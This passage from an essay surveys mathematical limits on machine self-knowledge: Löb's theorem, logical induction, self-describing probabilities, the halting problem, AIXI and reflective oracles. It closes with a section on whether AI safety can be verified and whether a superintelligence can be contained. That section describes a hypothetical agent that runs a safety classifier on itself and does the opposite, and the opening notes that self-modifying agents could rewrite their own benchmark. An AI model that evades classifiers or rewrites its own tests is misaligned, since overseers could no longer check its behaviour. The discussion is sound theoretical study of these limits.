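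Other systems can change more of themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own code as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while repairing software. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. We can still compare the results on an outside benchmark as long as the agents cannot change it. If an agent could rewrite the test too, a high score on the new test would be a reason to keep the rewrite only if the new test were sound, and the score could not establish that.

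## Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem prevents a machine that accepts only proofs from showing in general that a successor using the same system will be right. The machine could rely on test scores, but they would give it no guarantee. It could instead assign probabilities to sentences it has not proved, including sentences about its own reasoning. How much it can then believe about itself depends on which rules those probabilities must satisfy.

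### Uncertainty about arithmetic

We can know exactly which program a computer is running without knowing what it will output, either because we don't know its input or because we haven't finished the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking for longer will help us predict its output, but observing the world will not. In a talk on this work, Andrew Critch used the claim that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 to illustrate how confidence might change with thinking time. A reasonable person might give the claim a probability of 10 per cent after a minute and 1 per cent after a day, and would reject it given unlimited time. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need this kind of graded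 confidence before any proof is available.

Ordinary probability theory cannot describe such a reasoner. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Since 1+1=2 implies every theorem of arithmetic, every theorem must be at least as probable as 1+1=2. A reasoner who obeys the rules is therefore certain of every theorem from the start, even those nobody has proved. I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. The usual defence of the rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. This standard is far too strict in arithmetic, because a bookmaker can win such bets just by knowing one theorem that the reasoner does not.

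Call an assignment of probabilities to sentences coherent if every theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 1, and if the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities whenever Peano arithmetic proves that A and B are not both true. No program can estimate the probabilities of a coherent assignment to within a quarter, even if it can spend any finite amount of time on each sentence. Suppose one could. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D equivalent to "the program's estimate for D is below one half". The estimate comes from a finite computation, so Peano arithmetic can prove or refute D by checking that computation. If the estimate is below one half, D is a theorem and has probability 1, so the estimate is wrong by more than a half. If the estimate is one half or more, Peano arithmetic refutes D, so D has probability 0 and the estimate is wrong by at least a half.

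A program can still approach a coherent assignment by trial and error. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) builds on Feferman's 1960 observation that Peano arithmetic can define a consistent extension of itself that settles every sentence. Giving the sentences in such a theory probability 1 and all others probability 0 yields a coherent assignment, and averaging several such theories yields probabilities in between. The paper also considers a natural-looking rule that the probability of "some number has property Q" is the limit of the probabilities of "some number up to n has property Q". It shows that adding this rule gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. By Tarski's theorem, the language of arithmetic cannot even define such an assignment.

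### A probability assignment that describes itself

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a coherent assignment could be right about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, described their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They add to the language a symbol P, where P(⌜φ⌝) stands for the probability of φ. Write ℙ for the actual assignment, which covers all sentences of the enlarged language. Their reflection schema requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

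if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If φ has probability 0.6, for example, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies between 0.59 and 0.61, and the same holds for any narrower interval around 0.6. But the schema does not require it to give probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is exactly 0.6.

This small gap prevents the liar paradox. For a rational number p between 0 and 1, let D be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜D⌝) < p, or informally, "my probability is below p".

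- Suppose ℙ(D) is below p. By the schema, ℙ is certain of this, so it is certain of D. Then ℙ(D) is 1, which is not below p.
- Suppose ℙ(D) is above p. Then ℙ is certain that it is above p, so it is certain that D is false. Then ℙ(D) is 0, which is not above p.

So ℙ(D) is exactly p. The assignment gives probability 1 to ℙ(D) being within any given margin of p, but it gives probability p to ℙ(D) being below p and 1−p to ℙ(D) being p or more. If it had to give probability 1 to the exact value, it would also give probability 1 to D being false, and the contradiction would return.

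*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers sentences equivalent to the statement that their own probability is above a threshold p. The schema allows such a sentence to have probability 0, p or 1. By contrast, a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is provable always has a proof, by Löb's theorem.

To prove that a self-describing assignment exists, Christiano and his co-authors use a fixed-point theorem:

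1. Consider all coherent assignments for the enlarged language, with axioms that leave the symbol P open. The average of two coherent assignments is coherent, and so is the limit of a sequence of them.
2. For each assignment ℙ, let R(ℙ) be the set of coherent assignments that describe ℙ correctly. These give probability 1 to "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" whenever ℙ(φ) really lies between a and b.
3. R(ℙ) is never empty. We can interpret the symbol P as ℙ itself and give probability 1 to every sentence that is then true. The average of two correct descriptions is also a correct description.
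4. Suppose a sequence of assignments approaches ℙ, and correct descriptions of them approach ℚ. If ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so do the corresponding probabilities from some point in the sequence onwards. So ℚ describes ℙ correctly. This step would fail if the descriptions had to give exact values.
5. Under these conditions, an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some ℙ belongs to R(ℙ). This ℙ describes itself correctly.

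*How to express self-referential probability* takes another approach to sentences like D, adapting Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which leaves some sentences neither true nor false. For a problematic sentence, this approach may tell us only that its probability is somewhere from 0 to 1.

The 2013 proof does not give a way to find the assignment. Because the assignment is coherent, no program could compute it. It also cannot assign probability 1 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the schema. We used only those two properties to show that ℙ(D) = p. If ℙ assigned probability 1 to having both, it would also assign probability 1 to the claim that ℙ(D) is exactly p, and therefore to the claim that D is false. ℙ(D) would then be 0, not p.

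The assignment can also mislead an agent that acts on it. Benja Fallenstein showed that it brings back the procrastination paradox, in which an agent keeps putting off pressing a button. Suppose that at each time t the agent presses the button unless ℙ assigns probability 1 to its pressing the button later. Let U(t) be the sentence "the agent presses the button at time t or later", and suppose that ℙ(U(t)) is below 1 for some t. U(t+1) implies U(t), so ℙ(U(t+1)) is below 1 too. By the schema, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that ℙ(U(t+1)) is below 1, and therefore to the agent pressing the button at time t. But then ℙ(U(t)) is 1, which contradicts the supposition. So ℙ(U(t)) is 1 for every t, which means the agent is always certain that it will press the button later and therefore never presses it.

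### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a reasoner that a computer can run, and require its probabilities to be coherent only in the limit. A deductive process gives the reasoner a list of theorems that grows from day to day. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. Each day the reasoner assigns every sentence a probability, which we can think of as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true.

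Traders buy and sell these shares. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy can depend on prices up to and including day n's, but it must be continuous, so a tiny change in price causes only a small change in the amount the trader buys or sells.

We value a trader's holdings under every way of making sentences true or false that simple propositional logic allows, given the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all these possibilities and all days, its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader that bought one share a day would risk a finite sum until the proof appeared, then gain 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. If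 "A or B" is a theorem, one share of A and one share of B together pay at least $1, so a trader profits by buying both whenever they cost less than $1 in total.

The logical induction criterion requires that no such trader exploits the market. A reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one:

1. List all the traders. A program can do this by pairing every program with every possible time limit and stopping each program when its time runs out.
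2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. Combine all the copies into one large trading firm, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). All the copies together can lose at most $2.
4. Each day, set prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, however the open questions turn out. Over all days it then gains less than $1.

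If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and so could the whole firm. Since the firm's gains stay below $1, no trader can exploit the market.

The proof that suitable prices exist in step 4 uses a rule for adjusting prices. The rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, keeping prices between $0 and $1. The firm's strategy is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm tries all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one that comes close enough.

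The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges and that the limiting prices are coherent. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can check the individual cases. Suppose a fast program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... with ever longer proofs. The price of φₙ on day n then tends to $1, even if the deductive process will not reach a proof of φₙ until much later. If that price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit without limit by repeatedly buying a share and waiting for the proof, which the criterion rules out. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

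### What a logical inductor learns about itself

A program computes the logical inductor's prices, so arithmetic can express statements about them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove an introspection theorem about statements of the form "on day n, my price for φₙ is between a and b", where the sentences φₙ are any series that a fast program can write down. The inductor gives such a statement a probability close to 1 if the price is inside the interval by more than a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by more than that margin. Both the margin and the error shrink towards zero as n grows. The theorem guarantees nothing for prices within the margin of a or b, which is where the prices of self-referential sentences end up.

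Let χₙ be equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Suppose this price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days. On each of those days χₙ would be true, so a trader could buy a share for less than 79 cents and later collect $1. By waiting for each share to pay out before buying another, the trader could make unlimited profits at limited risk. If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could sell shares and never pay out on them. So the price must eventually stay between 79 and 81 cents. The same argument works for any narrower band around 80 cents, so the price tends to 80 cents.

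To profit from the remaining gap, a trader would have to buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at 80 cents or above, which is not a continuous strategy. It could get around the continuity requirement by calculating the exact price in advance and placing a fixed order. If the inductor's prices could be computed in polynomial time, some trader could do this, so no logical inductor can be that fast. In the long run, the inductor therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to its price for χₙ being between 79 and 81 cents, and a probability of about 80 per cent to that price being below 80. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ also keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 per cent. In the 2013 construction, the probability of the liar-like sentence is exactly p. Here the price can differ slightly from 80 cents, and χₙ is true if the price is below 80 cents and false otherwise.

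The consistency theorem concerns proofs of limited length. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. A finite search can confirm each of these sentences, so each is a theorem, and the inductor learns the pattern as it does for other theorems. The same holds for set theory, if it is consistent, even when the deductive process uses only Peano arithmetic.

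A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until it saw a contradiction would do as well on this test. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If a fast program lists such theories, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being consistent tends to 0, even when the theory's shortest proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to have found.

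The probability of the full statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" instead tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, and the theorem does not ensure that this limit is high. Suppose the price of a sentence that Peano arithmetic does not refute fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. Because the sentence might still be true, the possible value of these shares would have no limit, so the trader would exploit the market. The same argument applies to the negation. PA*, which adds the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, is itself consistent, so an inductor that learns only from Peano arithmetic never rules out that axiom.

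Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor's present probability for φₙ approaches its present expectation of the probability it will assign on a given later day. It does not, in the long run, expect to change its mind in a predictable direction. A stronger theorem is roughly that, for any probability p,

probability now of φ, given that my later probability of φ exceeds p ≥ p.

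Even if a logical inductor currently gives a sentence a low probability, it gives that sentence a probability of at least 95 per cent conditional on its later probability being above 95 per cent. This resembles the reflection principle, with high later probability in place of proof. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) are referring to this kind of result when they write, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process".

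The exact theorem is weaker in two respects. First, it replaces the condition "exceeds p" with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p. This is needed for sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below one half". On the supposition that its later probability will be one half or more, the inductor correctly concludes that the sentence is false. Second, the theorem compares two expected values and allows an error that shrinks towards zero. If the inductor's probability of ever becoming so confident also shrinks towards zero, the comparison holds trivially and doesn't show what the inductor would conclude if it did become so confident.

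### Why this does not contradict Gödel

Gödel's theorems still apply to the sentences a logical inductor becomes certain of. The probability it assigns to each theorem of Peano arithmetic tends to 1, and the probability it assigns to any other sentence tends to a limit below 1. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is not a theorem of Peano arithmetic, so its limiting probability is below 1.

We might instead treat every sentence with a probability above, say, 95 per cent as an assertion. These assertions need not be consistent. Suppose the inductor has no idea what two particular neighbouring digits of π are. It can then be 99 per cent confident that they are not 00, equally confident that they are not 01, and so on for all hundred pairs. Together, these beliefs rule out every possible pair. A formal system that contained all of them would prove everything, so the incompleteness theorems would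 place no limit on it. The inductor avoids absurd conclusions because its confidence falls as it combines uncertain claims.

The inductor's beliefs about its own prices are also inexact, since introspection always leaves a margin of error, and there is no general way to know when its beliefs have become accurate. Suppose we could compute, for each theorem and each margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its price against these predictions. If the sentence is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it is not, its price has a limit below $1, so it eventually falls outside some margin after the day computed for that margin. No program can decide which sentences are theorems, so no program can compute these days.

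### What the guarantees leave out

The results are hard to use because they set no date by which the prices must become reasonable. If we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, however absurdly, it remains a logical inductor, so its prices could be nonsense for the first billion days without violating any of the theorems. Mercier and colleagues raise a similar objection to any probabilities that a machine can compute only in the limit. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates improve. Mercier and colleagues consider probabilities of this kind useless to finite reasoners without such a rate.

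Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of their algorithm "abysmal" and do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which resembles practical methods for combining the predictions of many experts. Restricting their method to a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time, can make the resulting reasoner faster, but it then learns fewer patterns and loses some of the guarantees.

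A logical inductor may also fail to generalise, learning that each number in turn has some property without ever becoming certain that all numbers do. This is unavoidable. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no method which a program can approximate is, in the limit, both coherent and certain of every true universal sentence. The trial-and-error machine, which asserts every universal sentence until it finds a counterexample, does settle on all the true ones, but it does not draw all their consequences.

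More recent work has not removed these limits. Mercier and colleagues show that weakening the rules to refer to provability instead of truth makes coherent probabilities definable in arithmetic, but still not computable. *Math for AI safety* presents logical induction as one way to handle uncertainty about what programs will do. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites logical induction alongside a different approach, based on a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

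Logical induction gives an agent beliefs, but not a method for deciding what to do. The algorithm cannot focus on the question that matters for a decision. To compare its options, an agent must also ask what would happen if it chose each one. If its program is fixed, it will choose only one, so supposing that it chooses any other contradicts a fact about its program. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how well their reasoner handles such questions.

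The theorem on trust also covers only later probabilities of the same inductor, not those of a successor with a different design. Nor does it show that a successor with accurate beliefs will pursue the right goal. The analysis in *Tiling Without Omniscience* requires an agent's errors about its future choices to become small. Even if a logical inductor's errors shrink towards zero, the agent has to decide on a particular day, and the theorems do not establish how large its errors are by then.

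## Whether a machine can predict its own behaviour

A machine that has its own program could try to work out its later choices from the program's text, so it might not need to estimate them as a logical inductor does. But Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem rules out a method that can work out every program's behaviour from its text.

### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. If it halts, we can find out by running it. If it is still running after a million steps, it may stop at the next step or never. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to watching a kettle, where waiting can show that it boils but not that it never will.

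The halting problem asks for a program D that always stops and correctly answers, for any program p and input x, whether p halts on x. Suppose we have one:

1. Let G be a program that takes the text of a program p and uses D to find out whether p halts when its input is that same text.
2. If D answers that p halts, G runs forever. If D answers that p does not halt, G stops.
3. Give G its own text. If D answers that G halts, G runs forever. If D answers that G does not halt, G stops. D is wrong either way.

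So there is no such D. If someone offers an actual program as D, and it always answers, we can still predict what G does by running that program on this question and reversing its answer. Each method therefore fails on a program that we can easily predict with another method.

### A machine that defies its own forecast

Suppose a machine must announce whether it will turn left or right, and its program then makes it turn the other way. The machine cannot announce its turn correctly, however intelligent it is or however long it thinks. Unlike the halting problem, this case involves no endless computations.

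The machine can still know its program completely, including that it will turn right if it announces "left". An observer can also predict the turn by working out what the machine will announce and writing the opposite in a sealed envelope. The prediction fails only if the machine has to announce it.

Most machines are not like this. A machine that always does what it has announced can truthfully announce either turn. A correct announcement also exists if the machine announces a number between 0 and 1 and its later behaviour, measured on the same scale, depends continuously on that number. Brouwer's theorem, which also gave the prices for the market in sentences, then guarantees that at least one number, if announced, will match the behaviour that follows.

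Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, traces the idea to papers by Karl Popper and Donald MacKay. Popper suggested in 1950 that Gödelian paradoxes can prevent a system from predicting its own future behaviour. In 1960 MacKay based free will on a logical indeterminacy: a forecast of a woman's decision may be true as long as she doesn't know about it, yet she might not be right to accept it, because accepting it would change the state of her brain. Lloyd's own example is his wife, who could predict his order at their usual restaurant better than he could. He felt undecided until he ordered, but she knew every time that he would have the chile rellenos.

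Physical machines can also behave contrary to predictions. David Wolpert showed that for any finite prediction device, there is a physical situation that it predicts incorrectly. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives a method for building such situations in quantum experiments. For any procedure that must predict an outcome by a deadline, it constructs an experiment that the procedure fails to predict, in which the controller first runs the procedure on a description of the experiment itself. The failure comes from this self-reference and doesn't depend on quantum randomness.

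### When a forecast takes as long as the decision

A time limit makes every decision predictable in principle. Lloyd's example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee by a certain moment. If no answer by the deadline counts as "no", we can always find a machine's answer by running it until the deadline. Lloyd asks whether a general method could be quicker, and adapts a proof that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965:

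1. Let T be the number of steps allowed, which may grow with the length of the program and the problem. Suppose a method F forecasts every program's answer to every problem, and always finishes within T steps itself.
2. Let g be a program that takes the text of a program, uses F to forecast that program's answer when the problem is its own text, and gives the opposite answer.
3. Since g does little more than run F, it also finishes within T steps.
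4. Give g its own text. F forecasts g's answer, and g gives the opposite.

Lloyd concludes that any general method must sometimes take longer than T. Step 3 leaves out the few steps that g spends copying its input and reversing the answer, so strictly, the method must sometimes take at least nearly T steps. Pérez-Acle proves a result of this form for programs that check whether other programs obey a rule. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that about T² steps are enough to compute g's answers.

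Lloyd also writes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. The proof does not show this for every decision. A program that counts to a billion and then answers "yes" takes a billion steps to decide, but anyone who knows how it works can give its answer without counting. The proof also measures effort in steps rather than time, and Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than the brain works and so announces the decision first. A machine that simulates itself on its own hardware has no such speed advantage, so unless it finds a shortcut, predicting its decision takes at least as long as making it.

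In Lloyd's view, this explains why people feel free even if their brains are deterministic. He proposes a test in which a machine answers four questions about itself: whether it makes decisions, whether it makes them by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether it can model its own behaviour, and whether it can predict its decisions beforehand. If it answers yes to the first three and no to the last, it will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself, but Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could pass.

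### Charlesworth on understanding oneself

Many theorems about self-knowledge assume that a machine is consistent or truthful. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, looks for a limit that also holds for people, who make mistakes and contradict themselves. He treats any agent, whether a person, team or machine, as a function from inputs to outputs, both coded as numbers. Each question offers two sentences, "this program halts" and "this program does not halt", and only the agent's first answer counts. He proves that either no program reproduces the agent's outputs, or the agent fails to answer some question of this kind correctly.

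The proof again uses a program that reverses the prediction made about it. Suppose a program S reproduces the agent's outputs. By the recursion theorem, there is a program Q that runs S on the question of whether Q halts. If S answers "Q does not halt", Q halts. If S answers anything else, or never answers, Q runs forever. The agent therefore fails to give the true sentence in every case. Charlesworth offers the agent two sentences because, if it were given only one and that one were true, an agent that calls everything true would be right.

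Charlesworth combines this with Donald Knuth's criterion that a person does not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. If no program reproduces the agent, nobody can understand it in this sense. If a program does reproduce it, the agent has a blind spot about a variant of that program. He concludes that no person or finite group of people can fully comprehend their own inputs and outputs.

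The second half of this argument is weak. A machine that has a copy of its own program can teach a computer its own input-output behaviour by handing over the copy, so it meets Knuth's criterion. It fails only on a question built to falsify its first answer, and by the same theorem even a rock fails on such a question. The failure may also depend on the wording of the question. A program has many code numbers, and Charlesworth allows an agent to answer differently for each. An agent that replies "I don't know" when asked about Q may correctly say that Q runs forever when the question uses another code number for Q.

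### Strong predictors are complex

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies programs that learn to predict sequences of 0s and 1s. Such a predictor takes the bits so far and predicts the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong predictions. We call a predictor n-strong if it learns every sequence that some program of at most n bits can generate.

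An n-strong predictor exists for every n. Only finitely many programs have at most n bits, so a predictor could store all those that generate endless sequences and always follow the first one that fits the bits so far. But every n-strong predictor needs a description longer than n−c bits, where c is a fixed number. For any predictor p, consider the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of p's guess. A program can generate this sequence from a description of p and c further bits. If p's description had n−c bits or fewer, this program would have at most n bits, and p could not be n-strong because it gets every bit of the sequence wrong.

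This also limits what anyone can prove about predictors:

1. Take a formal system F that proves only truths. Write a program that searches F's proofs until it finds one that some predictor p is n-strong, and then prints p.
2. This program contains the rules of F and the number n. Writing n down takes few bits, about 20 if n is a million.
3. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of p. For large n, this contradicts the fact that every description of an n-strong predictor has more than n−c bits.
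4. So beyond some n, F does not prove of any predictor that it is n-strong.

Legg concludes that incompleteness limits the mathematical study of intelligent systems in general. The limit applies to proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity. Claims about practical predictors are much weaker. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm, better known for file compression, learns some complex sequences and not others, and the theorem does not rule out proving which ones it learns. A superintelligent machine that was n-strong for a large n could not prove this about itself in F, but it could still have an excellent record of predictions.

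### AIXI

Solomonoff's theory of prediction is short and elegant because it does not require the predictor to be computable. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, a formal model of an ideally intelligent agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it works. In each round the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and combines them into one forecast:

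ξ = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + w₃ν₃ + …

Here νᵢ is the probability that environment i assigns to a series of percepts given a series of actions, and the weights wᵢ are positive and add up to at most 1. Simpler environments usually get larger weights. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

No program can compute these forecasts. Suppose one could, and that there are only two possible percepts. Then a computable environment could produce, in each round, the percept to which ξ assigns the lower probability. This environment is in the mixture with some positive weight w, so ξ must always assign the whole series of percepts it produces a probability of at least w. But ξ gives each percept in the series a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the whole series is at most 1/1024 after ten rounds and eventually falls below w, which is a contradiction.

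AIXI is therefore harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments cannot include one that contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI cannot represent the possibility that an event in the world might rewrite its program.

Allowing more powerful environments does not help. Suppose the environments can consult a device that answers some class of questions no program can answer. If its answers are deterministic, an environment can use them to contradict any forecast that the device makes computable. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* explains that machines using the device therefore cannot compute the best predictor's forecasts, whichever questions it answers.

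Wyeth and Hutter also examine an agent that predicts its own actions by the same method as its percepts. They test it in an environment that returns each action as the next percept. For some series of actions, the agent never learns this rule well, and the probability it gives to the actual series of percepts tends to zero. Wyeth and Hutter chose these actions to cause this failure, and the agent might never choose them itself. If its predicted probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns any deterministic environment.

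### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Two machines that try to predict each other face the same problem. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If each could predict the other, the loser would have chosen differently, so they cannot both predict correctly. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes.

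*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with a hypothetical device, called a reflective oracle, that machines can consult about machines that use the same device. The machines may flip coins, and each eventually returns 0 or 1. A machine can ask the oracle whether a machine M returns 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

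Let M be a machine that asks whether it will return 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite:

- Suppose it returns 1 with a probability above one half. Then the oracle answers "yes", so M always returns 0, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose the probability is below one half. Then the oracle answers "no", so M always returns 1, which is also a contradiction.
- So the probability is exactly one half. The oracle can then answer "yes" half the time, which makes M return 1 half the time.

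Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy the rule for all such machines. A machine can use it to find its own probability of returning 1 to any precision, by asking whether that probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. But it can never confirm the exact value, because the oracle may answer randomly when the probability equals the threshold, and the machine can't tell a random answer from any other. The self-describing probability assignment of 2013 avoids the liar paradox through a similar limit on precision. A machine that does the opposite of what the oracle forecasts returns 1 with probability 1/2, so the oracle's prediction is correct but no more useful than a coin toss.

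In matching pennies, players who choose by consulting the oracle each play heads half the time. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues show that such players always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The players need to share the oracle because different oracles can produce different equilibria of the same game. When two cars meet on a narrow road, for example, both drivers keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another. If the drivers consult separate oracles, one may keep left while the other keeps right, and they crash even though both oracles satisfy the rule.

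A reflective oracle allows a version of AIXI that belongs to the same class of machines as its environments, so it can consider worlds that contain it. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracle can be approximated by trial and error, in Putnam's sense. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than any proved for the original AIXI. But the agent still has unlimited computing time, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement.

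### Agents that include themselves in their predictions

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to solve an old problem in game theory. Players who learn about each other need to start with beliefs that do not exclude what the others do. If the others also choose best responses to their beliefs, the set of strategies a player considers must include those best responses, which are usually harder to compute than the strategies they respond to. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set that contains all computable strategies and the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in it.

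The same construction also applies to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and learns to predict its own later actions. This requires the best policy to be among those the agent considers possible for itself, which the reflective oracle ensures.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their percepts and their own actions together. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In standard game theory, each should defect, because neither choice causes the other. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects its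 copy to choose the same, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, and a reflective oracle does not settle the question.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* shows how a predictor can benefit from considering itself. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern. With a reflective oracle, a hypothesis can apply the rule to every second bit and copy the predictor's own forecasts for the others. The predictor's total loss, a measure of how much probability it failed to give to what happened, can exceed that of any hypothesis in its class by only a finite amount. The predictor and this hypothesis make the same forecasts for the other bits, so the predictor's total loss on the repeated bits cannot exceed that finite amount,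 which means it learns the rule.

### Predicting harm

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether it has such a property. For example, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that no program can tell in general whether another adds 1 to every number it receives. The theorem does not cover features of a program's text, such as its length.

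*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the usual proof. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks P (if it has P, we consider the opposite property), and let q be a program that has P. For any program x and input w, we can write a new program that runs x on w, ignores the result, and then does whatever q does. This new program has P if x halts on w; otherwise it never outputs anything, so it lacks P. So if we could always decide whether a program has P, we could solve the halting problem.

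Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply such reasoning to the control of a superintelligent machine in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They assume that the machine's program could include any program at all, with input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating the machine's program, which they consider impossible in theory and in practice. Their argument centres on the program "run x on w, then do harm". It does harm exactly when x halts on w, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it will do harm.

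*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) adds that any program that classifies every agent as safe or unsafe misclassifies at least one. That agent runs the classifier on itself and then does the opposite of what the classifier predicts, like the machine that defies its own announcement.

These results concern a single procedure for all programs, and they leave open what we can prove about any particular one. For example, we can tell from its text that "Run x on w, then stop" does no harm whether or not x halts, provided that running x cannot affect the outside world, so we don't need to solve the halting problem. *Pandora's Toolbox* objects that a test for only some agents moves the difficulty to deciding which agents the test works for. But that decision can be easy, as when a checker reads each program and accepts only those that contain no instruction for sending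 data out of the computer. Such a checker will reject many safe programs, but it will never accept one that sends data out.

Pérez-Acle studies how far such checkers can go. Suppose a checker reads programs before they run and enforces the rule "never open the safe". Running a program for long enough reveals any violation, but no sound method certifies every program that obeys the rule. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and open the safe if it finds one, so certifying it would prove the conjecture. Under other rules, even a violation may be impossible to confirm. If the rule is "answer every request eventually", a program that has answered every request so far may fail to answer a later one, and one that has not answered yet may still do so.

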